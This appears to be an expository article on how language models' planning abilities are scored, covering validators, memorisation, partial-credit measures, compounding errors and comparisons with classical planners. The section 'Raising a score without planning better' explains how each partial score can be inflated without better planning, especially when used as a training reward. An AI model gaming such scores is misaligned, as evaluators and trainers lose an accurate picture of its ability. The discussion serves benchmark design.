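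GPT-5.4 did best, meeting every requirement in 63.2% of problems at its highest reasoning setting. Its next two settings, "high" and "medium", had almost the same All-pass score, 58.6% and 58.1%, but "high" met fewer requirements on average, 84.6% against 90.0%. Blank answers could explain this gap, because they meet no requirements. If the other failed answers met the same share of requirements in both settings, blank answers on about 7% more of the problems at "high" would account for it. Zhao and colleagues exclude refusals and blank answers from their error analysis, so its percentages cover only faults in answers that contained something to judge.

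### What a validator can't guarantee about the problems

A validator checks whether a plan solves a given problem, not whether the problem is a good test. One common concern is that the model has already seen the problem. VAL accepts a memorised plan just as it accepts a new one. Katz and colleagues point out that solutions to many standard planning problems are public. Some well-known tests for language models, such as the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, took their problems from websites. Katz and colleagues also cite evidence that leading models have memorised published PDDL and that overlap with training data can substantially inflate scores.

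The International Planning Competition keeps its test problems secret. All seven domains in the 2023 classical track were new, and the rules for the 2026 numeric tracks, on problems with numerical quantities, also keep the domains and problems hidden until the evaluation. For language models, Katz and colleagues recommend generating new random problems for each evaluation, and note that generators exist for more than 60 PDDL domains.

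Two planning problems can differ only in the names of their objects. With the hand empty, four coloured blocks can form 73 arrangements, which gives 5,256 problems whose start and goal are different complete arrangements. If problems count as the same whenever swapping colours turns one into the other, only 223 remain. If a generator produced 600 different problems of this kind, at least 377 would therefore have the same structure as an earlier one. If those 600 were split randomly into training and test sets, many of the same structures would probably appear in both.

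Problems with different structures can have nearly the same solution. In the *PlanBench* prompt, replacing blue with yellow in the first two steps of the solved example's plan, and with red in the last, gives plan B. GPT-4 answered with plan A, so it didn't just make these substitutions, but a model that did would have succeeded.

Katz and colleagues therefore recommend splitting training and test problems by structure. The training problems might have three to seven blocks, for example, and the test problems up to 20. They add that the number of blocks can be misleading. Moving a block takes two actions, so a plan of at most ten steps can move only five blocks, however many others are on the table. If the generator keeps only problems with such short plans, the larger problems hardly differ from the smaller ones. Researchers need to check that the test problems require longer or more complex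 plans.

A validator also can't determine whether a problem has a solution. If the goal were for orange to be on red and red on orange, VAL would reject every plan, and the benchmark would record a failure for every model. The reference plans in *PlanBench* guard against this, because a planner has to find a valid plan for each problem before it enters the benchmark. The 2023 classical competition had a similar safeguard. All but one of its domains came with a solver or with a generator that supplied a solution with each problem. If a planner runs out of time, the problem may still have a solution.

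Without a planner or validator, it is harder to tell a difficult problem from a faulty one. To make *PlanningBench* challenging, Zhao and colleagues had one model write problems, a second try to solve them and a third check the answers. Whenever the second model succeeded, the first wrote a harder version. A problem with contradictory requirements would also seem difficult, since no answer could meet them all. Human reviewers are the main protection against such faults. In the batch they audited, 86% needed at most minor changes, but the other 14% needed corrections to the source.

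Difficulty depends on the task and on the solver. A problem that is hard to solve optimally may be easy if any valid plan will do, as in Blocksworld. Taitler and colleagues found this pattern in the 2023 competition, in a domain about fitting quantum circuits onto hardware. Gripper, from an earlier competition, contains many interchangeable objects, which made it difficult for planners that search forward from the initial state, but that is no reason to expect it to be difficult for a language model. Plan length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since GPT-4 didn't necessarily do better on *PlanBench* problems with shorter optimal plans.

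One proposed response to memorisation is harder, more realistic tests. Katz and colleagues agree that tests should be robust to memorisation, but they warn that realistic tasks often lack reliable validation. A single score on these tasks can also combine reading, searching for information, using tools, planning and formatting. Katz and colleagues recommend reporting results for each stage, or using versions of the task that isolate one ability. For *PlanBench*, the results for each stage could show whether an answer contained a plan, whether every action was applicable, and whether the plan reached the goal.

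## Scores that give credit to partly correct plans

A success rate treats all invalid plans alike. Suppose two models attempt a problem that takes 100 steps to solve. One plan has an impossible action at step 2 and the other has one at step 99, yet both count as failures. On a hard enough set of problems, several generations of models in a row can score 0%, and the success rate won't show whether they are improving. Valmeekam and colleagues recognised this limit and suggested, in the conclusion of *PlanBench*, adding measures of partial correctness to the benchmark.

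A plan can be partly correct in several ways, though, and the measures often disagree about which of two plans is better.

### Six measures and their formulas

In the table below, *n* is the number of actions in a plan, and *e* is the number of actions before the first inapplicable one, or *n* if every action is applicable. *s*ₑ is the last state the plan reaches. The reference plan has *m* actions, and *L* is the length of the longest series of actions that the two plans share in the same order, with or without gaps. *C* is the plan's cost, and *C*\* is the lowest known cost for the problem.

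| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Executability rate | Executable plans ÷ all answers |
| Executable prefix share | *e* ÷ *n* |
| Share of goal facts achieved | Goal facts true in *s*ₑ ÷ all goal facts |
| Overlap with a reference plan | *L* ÷ the larger of *n* and *m* |
| Edits to a valid plan | Fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of actions that make the plan valid |
| Quality score | *C*\* ÷ *C* for a valid plan, 0 for any other answer |

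The executability rate describes a whole set of answers, while the other measures give each plan its own score, which researchers can then average.

Scoring a plan by its share of goal facts requires a rule for plans that contain an impossible action. The formula here stops at the first such action, so plan C (unstack yellow from orange, pick up orange, stack orange on red) gets no credit. A grader who applied the effects of every action anyway would give it full credit.

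Finding the fewest edits that make a plan valid is as hard as optimal planning. For an empty plan, the fewest insertions needed equals the length of the shortest valid plan, so a fast general method for counting edits would also find that length. Researchers therefore count the edits to one particular valid plan. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave models' plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a flawed plan bit by bit. On average, GPT-4's Blocksworld plans were 4.15 edits away from LPG's repaired versions, and InstructGPT-3's were 7.22 away. When misleading words replaced the familiar names, GPT-4's average rose to 7.77. LPG doesn't try to minimize its edits, so the nearest valid plans may have been closer.

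The same experiment also measured how useful a flawed plan is to a planner. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, 15.8 from an empty plan, and 20.07 from a random plan of the same length. With the misleading names, GPT-4's plans did not help, since LPG needed 16.09 steps. In ordinary Blocksworld, they shortened the search but led to longer repaired plans, which averaged 10.76 actions, compared with 8.45 when LPG started from an empty plan.

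The quality score comes from the International Planning Competition's satisficing track. Katz and colleagues consider a count of solved problems more suitable for optimal planning, where all plans for a problem should have the same cost. They recommend the quality score for satisficing planning, where one valid plan can have a much lower cost than another. *C*\* is the lowest cost anyone has found so far, so a planner's score can fall when a competitor finds a lower-cost plan.

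### A composite score

Some researchers combine several comparisons into one number. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, propose a score between 0 and 1. In the 2026 version of their method, a valid plan scores the length of the optimal plan divided by its own length. For an invalid plan with *n* actions, the formula is

score = length factor × ½ × (average similarity of the actions + weighted overlap ÷ *n*).

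The score compares each plan with a reference plan, chosen from the five lowest-cost plans that a planner finds. An action has a similarity of 1 if the reference plan has the same action in the same position, and 0.5 if it has that action in another position. If only the action's name or its objects match, the similarity depends on how closely related the words are. A weighted overlap adds two thirds of the length of the longest unbroken run of shared actions to one third of the length of the longest series with gaps allowed. A length factor reduces the score if the plan is longer or shorter than the reference. A plan shorter than the optimal one loses twice as much for each action of difference, because it must be missing steps.

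With plan B as the reference, plan C's three actions have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.67. The last two are lower because the missing step shifts them out of position. The longest unbroken run has two actions and the longest series has three, so the weighted overlap is 2.33, or 0.78 per action. The length factor is 0.75 because plan C has three actions instead of four. The result is 0.75 × ½ × (0.67 + 0.78), or 0.54.

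A plan may also be right except for a mix-up, such as two blocks with their names swapped throughout. Armony and colleagues therefore look for a better version of each invalid plan by rotating the order of its actions and renaming its objects consistently. The final score averages the original plan's score and the best version's. Neither change improves plan C, so its score stays at 0.54.

The weights are a matter of judgement. Armony and colleagues give unbroken runs more weight because they are harder to produce and, in their view, stronger evidence of reasoning. But a single missing action can break a run, as in plan C. If an action in the wrong position counted fully instead of half, plan C would score 0.67, the same as plan A, which is valid.

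The choice of reference plan can also affect the score. On the larger Blocksworld problems, plans scored an average of 0.43 against a reference chosen from five plans and 0.73 when the reference was always the optimal plan. One would expect the opposite, since a wider choice should allow a closer match. In the other four sets of problems, the choice made almost no difference.

Armony and colleagues support the composite score by reporting that it correlates with their other measures slightly better than the success rate does (0.628 against 0.598). However, several of those measures use the same comparison with the reference plan as the composite score, so some of the correlation comes from this overlap.

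### The four plans compared

The table shows the scores for the four example plans. Plan A reaches the goal with two unnecessary steps, plan B is optimal, plan C lacks the step that puts yellow down, and plan D puts orange back on the table instead of stacking it on red.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Executable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
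| Executable prefix share | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of goal facts achieved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with plan B | 2/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Edits to the nearest valid plan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Edits to plan B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality score | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Composite score | 0.67 | 1 | 0.54 | About 0.8 |

Across the four plans, the success rate is 50% and the executability rate is 75%.

Plans C and D each need one edit, but their executable prefix shares are 1/3 and 1. The shares differ because they depend on where the first impossible action comes, not on how much of the plan has to change. Even plans with the same kind of fault can have very different prefix shares. If plan B were missing its last step instead of its second, it would still need one edit, but its prefix share would be 1.

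The composite score ranks plan D above plan A, even though only plan A would end with orange on red. Plan D gets credit for sharing its first three actions with plan B, while plan A, because it is valid, is scored only on its length. Scoring plans by their overlap with plan B has the same fault. Both measures can describe how a failed plan went wrong, but they are unsafe for choosing between plans unless a validator has first identified the valid ones.

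The most useful measure for a failed plan depends on how the plan will be used. Someone who wants to repair it needs to know the number of edits. For a robot that stops at the first impossible action, the prefix share measures how much of the plan it will carry out, though carrying out more is not always better. In Fox and Long's example of the dark basement, an agent that strikes its only match and then fails to pick up the coin gets further through its plan than one that fails before striking the match, but it is worse off because it can no longer reach the coin.

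### Raising a score without planning better

Each of these scores can rise without better planning. Harmless actions at the start of a plan raise its prefix share. Suppose a model lifts yellow off orange and puts it back ten times, then continues with plan C. The first 21 of its 23 actions are applicable, so the prefix share is 91% instead of 33%. The executability rate is even easier to raise, because "unstack yellow from orange" is an executable plan by itself.

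Scoring a plan by the share of goal facts it achieves can give it credit for facts that were already true at the start. Suppose the goal is a single tower with orange on red, red on blue and blue on yellow. Red starts on blue, so an empty plan achieves 1/3 of the goal. Plan B raises this to 2/3 by putting orange on red. After Plan B, the goal is still ten actions away, as it was at the start, because orange and red must come off before blue can go on yellow. The shortest valid plan begins by putting every block on the table. After four actions it has achieved none of the goal facts, although it needs only six more actions.

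Scoring a plan by its overlap with a reference plan rewards common patterns. Many Blocksworld plans begin by moving blocks to the table, so a model that always begins this way will get some credit whatever the goal is.

Counting edits can favour an empty plan over a longer wrong one. For the *PlanBench* problem, an empty plan is four edits from plan B, while a plan of six wrong actions may be six edits away. Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer plan removes this advantage, since both plans then score 1, the worst possible result.

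The quality score is the hardest to inflate because an invalid plan scores zero. But discarding missing answers can still inflate it, because a model could then skip any problem for which it would find only an inefficient plan.

A model that answers a benchmark once is unlikely to use such tricks. They are a more serious concern when a partial score is used as a training reward, because training then favours whatever raises the score.

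### Plans judged by looser rules

Another way to give partial credit is to relax the rules and see which plans then pass. Planning researchers often simplify problems this way, mainly to help planners estimate how far a state is from the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4's plans under two such simplifications. One ignores preconditions, so every action is possible at any time. The other ignores delete effects, so a fact stays true once it becomes true.

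Plan C reaches the goal if a grader ignores either preconditions or delete effects. If the grader ignores delete effects, the hand counts as both holding yellow and empty after it unstacks yellow, so it can pick up orange and stack it on red. Plan D fails under both rules because none of its actions puts orange on red.

When preconditions and delete effects are both ignored, the order of the actions doesn't matter. A plan passes if every goal fact is either true at the start or an effect of some action in the plan. About 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans failed even this test, so adding a forgotten step like the one in plan C would not necessarily have fixed them. The test separates plans that leave out part of the goal from plans that include what the goal requires but break a rule, whereas a success rate counts both as failures.

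The test says little about the plans that pass it, since "stack orange on red" still passes by itself.

### Counting constraints in TravelPlanner

Travel plans usually have no PDDL domain, so partial credit can't come from a simulation. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks each itinerary against a list of constraints. The benchmark has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. In the original setting, a model has to search databases of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then deliver a plan within 30 steps. A program extracts the plan's details, and scripts check them.

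Eight of the constraints are commonsense ones that the request doesn't state. For example, every place must exist in the databases, each day's activities must be in that day's city, and no restaurant may appear twice. The request states the other constraints, called hard constraints, such as a budget, a type of room or a refusal to fly. For each request, human annotators wrote a plan that met all the constraints, so every problem has at least one solution.

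Xie and colleagues count satisfied constraints in two ways:

micro pass rate = constraints satisfied in all plans ÷ constraints that apply to all plans

macro pass rate = plans that satisfy all their constraints ÷ all plans

If two plans each satisfy seven of the eight commonsense constraints, the micro pass rate is 14/16, or 87.5%, and the macro pass rate is zero. If one plan satisfies all eight and the other only six, the micro rate is the same but the macro rate is 50%. The benchmark calculates both rates separately for commonsense and hard constraints. A final pass rate counts only plans that satisfy every constraint of both kinds. In 2024, GPT-4 had a final pass rate of 0.6%, and the other models tested had a rate of zero.

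*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) adopts all of these measures, and *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports them for a system of several cooperating agents. With an eight-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, that system had the following results on the test requests.

| Constraints | Micro pass rate | Macro pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 94.6% | 67.0% |
| Hard | 50.5% | 66.1% |
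| Both kinds together (final pass rate) | | 52.7% |

The first row shows how much the score depends on the method of counting. The system satisfied almost 95% of the commonsense constraints, but a third of its plans broke at least one. If all eight constraints apply to every plan, the faulty plans broke an average of only about 1.3 each.

In the second row, the micro rate is surprisingly lower than the macro rate. This can happen because requests differ in their number of hard constraints. If two plans each satisfy their only hard constraint and a third satisfies none of its four, the micro rate is 2/6, or 33%, and the macro rate is 2/3, or 67%. On a smaller set of validation requests, the micro rate was higher, as usual, at 76.9% compared with a macro rate of 63.3%. *HiMAP-Travel* attributes the difference to the mix of requests in the two sets. A micro rate for hard constraints is therefore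 hard to compare across sets of requests.

Requiring every constraint is harder to justify in travel planning than in classical planning. In classical planning, an impossible action leaves the plan with no defined outcome, so nothing after it can count. A trip with two dinners at the same restaurant can still go ahead, and some travellers would prefer it, but that repetition lowers the final pass rate as much as a missing hotel does. It would be more informative to require all the constraints that make a trip possible and score matters of taste separately.

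### How errors add up over a long plan

The gap between the micro and macro rates is an example of a general effect. The more parts an answer has, the less likely it is that all of them are right. Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right with probability *p*, whatever happened in the earlier steps. It then gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.99, that is about 0.90 for a 10-step plan and 0.37 for a 100-step plan.

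Applying the same formula to TravelPlanner's eight commonsense constraints instead of steps gives 0.946⁸, or about 64%. The macro rate was 67%, so independence is a fair approximation here.

The executable prefix's average share of the plan falls more slowly. An action belongs to the executable prefix only if it and all the actions before it are applicable. If each of a plan's *n* actions is applicable with probability *p*, the average share is (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ) ÷ *n*.

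| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right | Average prefix share for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 95% |

The formula can also be solved for the plan length at which the success rate drops to some level *s*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this length as ln *s* ÷ ln *p*, rounded up. For a success rate of 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step can manage about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can manage about 693. Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the possible length grows roughly tenfold. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, can therefore allow much longer plans.

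### Sudden jumps in success

Suppose three models of increasing size have the three accuracies in the table. On 100-step plans, the smallest model almost always fails, the next succeeds about a third of the time, and the largest nearly always succeeds. On a graph of success rates, the ability to plan would seem to appear suddenly, even though the smallest model already gets 90% of steps right.

Researchers had reported many such jumps on other tasks. They call abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones *emergent abilities*. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. An exact-match score for arithmetic gives no credit unless every digit is right, just as plan validity gives none unless every step is possible. According to the survey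 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer et al. rescored GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplication and addition by counting the tokens that would have to change to make an answer correct, and the sudden jump became a smooth improvement.

The survey questions whether that count measures arithmetic ability. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Plan C has the same problem. It is one edit from a valid plan, but it leaves yellow in the hand and orange still on the table. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a word-unscrambling task, the number of token edits separated easy questions from hard ones poorly and correlated only weakly with getting the whole answer right. A smooth score like this would help little in predicting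 when a model will start to succeed.

Some jumps in performance remain when the measure changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes three tasks on which the jump remained under every measure tried, including some that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests over the course of training. Performance began to improve only after the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level, even when the score was the probability a model gave to the right answer. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps could be genuine.

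A jump in the success rate on planning tasks may not reflect a sudden change in a model's inner workings, because a steady improvement in single steps could be enough to produce it. The jump still matters to anyone who needs a valid plan of 100 steps, because a model with 90% accuracy per step would almost never produce one.

### When steps are not independent

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the plan and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for the calculation, then tested what happens in practice. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

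When they answered without reasoning first, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had gotten every turn right in fewer than half of the trials. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which suggests that length alone does some harm. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, mostly avoided this drop. But models made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were just as prone to this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not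 show this effect.

These two causes affect planning scores differently. If accuracy falls with length even after a perfect start, long plans are less likely to be valid than *p*ⁿ predicts. If one error leads to more, neither the success rate nor the executable prefix share changes, because the first impossible action has already made the plan invalid and ended the prefix. Only scores that depend on later actions, such as the overlap with a reference plan or the number of edits, get worse.

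Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. With reasoning allowed, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, these lengths would correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. All three models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than planning, so the figures mainly illustrate that small differences in per-step accuracy can greatly change how many steps a model can complete.

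In planning, there are further reasons to doubt that errors at different steps are independent. A model that reasons before it answers can correct a mistake before it writes the final plan, and only the final plan is scored. A model that applies a rule wrongly makes the same mistake repeatedly. If it plans as though the hand can hold two blocks, it may fail a four-step problem as often as a 40-step one. A model that puts every block on the table first may do almost as well with 20 blocks as with five. A problem may also have many valid plans, so a step that differs from the reference plan is not necessarily an error.

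Average step accuracy across problems can also mislead. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the problems and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, which would imply a 37% success rate on 100-step plans. The actual rate would be 57%, because the model solves all of the first half and about 13% of the second.

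## How the scoring standard changes findings about models

Language models looked like poor planners in the first large tests under the strict standard. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems in *PlanBench*, and Valmeekam and colleagues got only 41 valid plans from InstructGPT-3. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve more problems from a much harder set than the winners of the International Planning Competition could. Much of that change is real progress, but results under the same standard also depend on the task, the prompt, the limits on each answer and how missing answers are counted.

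### From GPT-4 to o1

The choice of task alone could have reversed the 2023 finding. When the new problem was the solved example with its goal facts reordered, GPT-4 succeeded 461 times out of 600 and InstructGPT-3 467 times. A model can pass that test by copying the example's plan, so InstructGPT-3's slight lead means little. Requiring optimal plans changed little. When Valmeekam and colleagues asked for an optimal plan, GPT-4 found one for 198 problems.

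The solved example in the prompt also affected the results. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave ten models the same 600 problems with and without the example. The table includes five of these models.

| Model | Valid plans with a solved example | Valid plans without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 |
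| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 68 | 3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest when the prompt included the example, and Llama 3.1 405B scored highest when it didn't, so which model planned best depended on the prompt. On the obfuscated version with misleading words, every model scored below 5% with either prompt. GPT-4 scored only 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back into the ordinary ones.

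OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote a long reasoning trace before each answer, was an exception to this pattern. Without a solved example, it produced valid plans for 587 of the 600 problems, or 97.8%. It solved 52.8% when misleading words replaced the names and 37.3% when random strings replaced them. The model did not always follow the required format, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini translate its answers into PDDL. Under the older extraction rules, some of its valid plans would probably have counted as failures.

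On 110 larger Blocksworld problems, with six to 20 blocks and optimal plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's success rate dropped to 23.6%. A constant error rate per step can't explain a drop this large. Even if all the original problems had needed only two steps and all the larger ones 40, a constant rate would have given a success rate of about 64% on the larger ones. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped the number of reasoning tokens per problem, which may have lowered the score.

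The researchers also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. It identified 27% as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54%. For the other 19%, it returned a dot or an "empty plan" marker without explanation. The researchers marked these answers wrong because an empty plan is correct only if the goal already holds. A lenient grader could have interpreted them as meaning that no plan exists and reported 46% instead of 27%.

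The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a quarter of a second on each. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on the ordinary ones and cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

### Frontier models against planners

In the 2026 version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues moved to problems that are hard even for planners. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition's learning track, 360 in total. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in *PlanBench*. Each model received the domain and the problem in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist with a reminder that every action must be applicable in its state. It had one attempt, no tools, and no limit on output length beyond the provider's own. VAL checked every plan.

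Three planners attempted the same problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204. DecStar, which won the competition's agile track in 2023, solved 227, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track that year, solved 234.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, Gemini 3 Pro 233, GPT-5 205, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and DeepSeek-R1 157. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

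| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
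| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliveries by vehicle) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Without the Childsnack domain, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. The three planners also have different strengths, so someone who chose the best of them for each domain would solve 253 problems, more than any single model. Still, a general-purpose language model now belongs in the same comparison as these planners, which was plainly untrue in 2023.

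Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since each model attempted each problem only once. With random strings in place of the ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems, though there is no obvious reason why meaningless names would help.

With obfuscation, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems (5.7%), GPT-5 53 fewer (25.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 64 fewer (40.8%). In its reasoning traces, Gemini often still recognised the domain, for example by identifying Sokoban from the grid and the pushing of boxes. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

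The number of problems the model solved fell by seven in both groups of domains, from 141 to 134 in the four it did not recognise and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been far larger in the unrecognised domains. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the model's ability can't be reduced to recalling known domains. That seems right, although recognition may still have helped within the four familiar ones.

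The models' plans were often long. Several exceeded 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, so its results there are stronger evidence of accurate tracking of the blocks over a long plan than of search.

Planners remain far more efficient than the language models, which consume orders of magnitude more energy and time, according to Corrêa and colleagues. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single obfuscated problem. The results therefore compare what each system can solve under its usual conditions. With equal computing resources, the planners might have solved more.

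The competition disqualifies a planner that produces invalid plans in more than one domain, and this rule could also have changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at least one problem in every domain except Spanner. If it produced an invalid plan, rather than no plan, in at least two of those domains, the model by itself would have been disqualified. Corrêa and colleagues count only the plans that VAL accepted, which amounts to scoring the model and the validator as one system.

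### Equal success rates and different failures

Armony and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion from plans they generated between June and September 2026. They used *PlanBench*'s programs to write prompts and read answers, and VAL to check the plans. The problems came in five sets of 100: Blocksworld with three blocks, Blocksworld with more blocks, Logistics, Elevator, and Satellite, in which satellites must take specified images. They tested eight models. Four were commercial (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and four were small open models, two from Google's Gemma 4 series and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 series.

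Every model received every problem in four forms, for a total of 16,000 answers. One form was in PDDL with a solved example. The other three were in English: one with a solved example, one without, and one with instructions to track the state step by step.

In Satellite, three models had the same success rate but failed in different ways.

| Model | Valid | Executable but not valid | Not executable |
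|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT 6 Sol | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 15% | 46% |

The executability rate is the sum of the first two columns: 0.74 for Claude, 0.97 for GPT 6 Sol and 0.54 for Gemini. Judged by success rate alone, the three models would look interchangeable. GPT 6 Sol almost never broke a rule, though more than half of its plans missed the goal. Most of Gemini's failed plans contained an impossible action. GPT 6 Sol would be the safer choice for a robot where attempting an impossible action does damage.

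The four prompts led to a similar contrast.

| Prompt for Satellite | Success rate | Executability rate |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL with a solved example | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| English with step-by-step state tracking | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| English with a solved example | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| English without an example | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The state-tracking and PDDL averages cover different models, so they don't establish that state tracking makes plans executable while PDDL makes them valid. None of the four small models has a result for Satellite with the state-tracking prompt, presumably because none of them gave a usable answer. Their poor plans therefore lower only the PDDL average.

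Among the large models alone, the trade-off mostly disappears. Switching from state-tracking prompts to PDDL prompts raised the success rate from 0.27 to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.11 to 1.00 for GPT 6 Sol, and from 0.25 to 0.99 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average executable prefix share was between 0.88 and 1.00 under both prompts, so PDDL prompts were about as good for avoiding impossible actions.

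### Answers that drop out of the count

Armony and colleagues discarded 5,479 of the 16,000 answers because the model produced nothing, ran past the 30-minute limit, or wrote something the program could not read as a plan. They calculated all their rates from the remaining 10,521.

They report that 38.92% of those plans fail at the first action, and that these make up 58.3% of the invalid plans. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 67% of the plans were invalid, so about 33%, or roughly 3,500, were valid. If the discarded answers counted as failures, as they do in *PlanBench*, the success rate would be about 22%. These estimates are rough because they use rounded percentages, but the 11-point gap is much too large to come from rounding.

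The choice also affects comparisons between models. In Logistics with PDDL prompts, the small Qwen3 14B and Claude Opus 4.8 both have a success rate of 0.50. Qwen also averages 1.33 edits per plan and an executable prefix share of 0.67 on these problems. All three of its averages could come from only six plans. If Qwen wrote only six readable plans for 100 problems, its success rate over all 100 would be 3%.

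Discarding failed answers can make sense for studying how plans go wrong, which was one of Armony and colleagues' purposes, because an empty answer has no first impossible action to locate. Discarding them is harder to justify when the claim is about how often models can plan.

### Failures at the first step

Armony and colleagues interpret the many failures at the first action as a sign that models don't track the state. They point out that the models' plans average only 3.55 executable actions, while optimal plans average 9.47.

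Plans fail at the first step surprisingly often. Across the five problem sets, the average executability rate is about 0.49. If plans had 9.47 actions and every action had the same chance *p* of being applicable, then *p*^9.47 = 0.49, which gives *p* ≈ 0.93. Only about 7% of plans should then fail at the first step. The actual figure was 38.9%. The calculation is rough, because it treats all models and problems as alike and uses the length of optimal plans in place of the models' own. But no reasonable correction would close the gap, so the errors can't be spread evenly over the steps.

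The detailed results suggest a more ordinary cause than a failure to track the state. In 15 of the 20 combinations of problem set and prompt, the average executable prefix share lies between 0.53 and 0.96. In the other five it is at most 0.02, so nearly every plan failed at or very near its first action. Those five are the harder Blocksworld set in English, with and without an example, and Logistics with all three English prompts.

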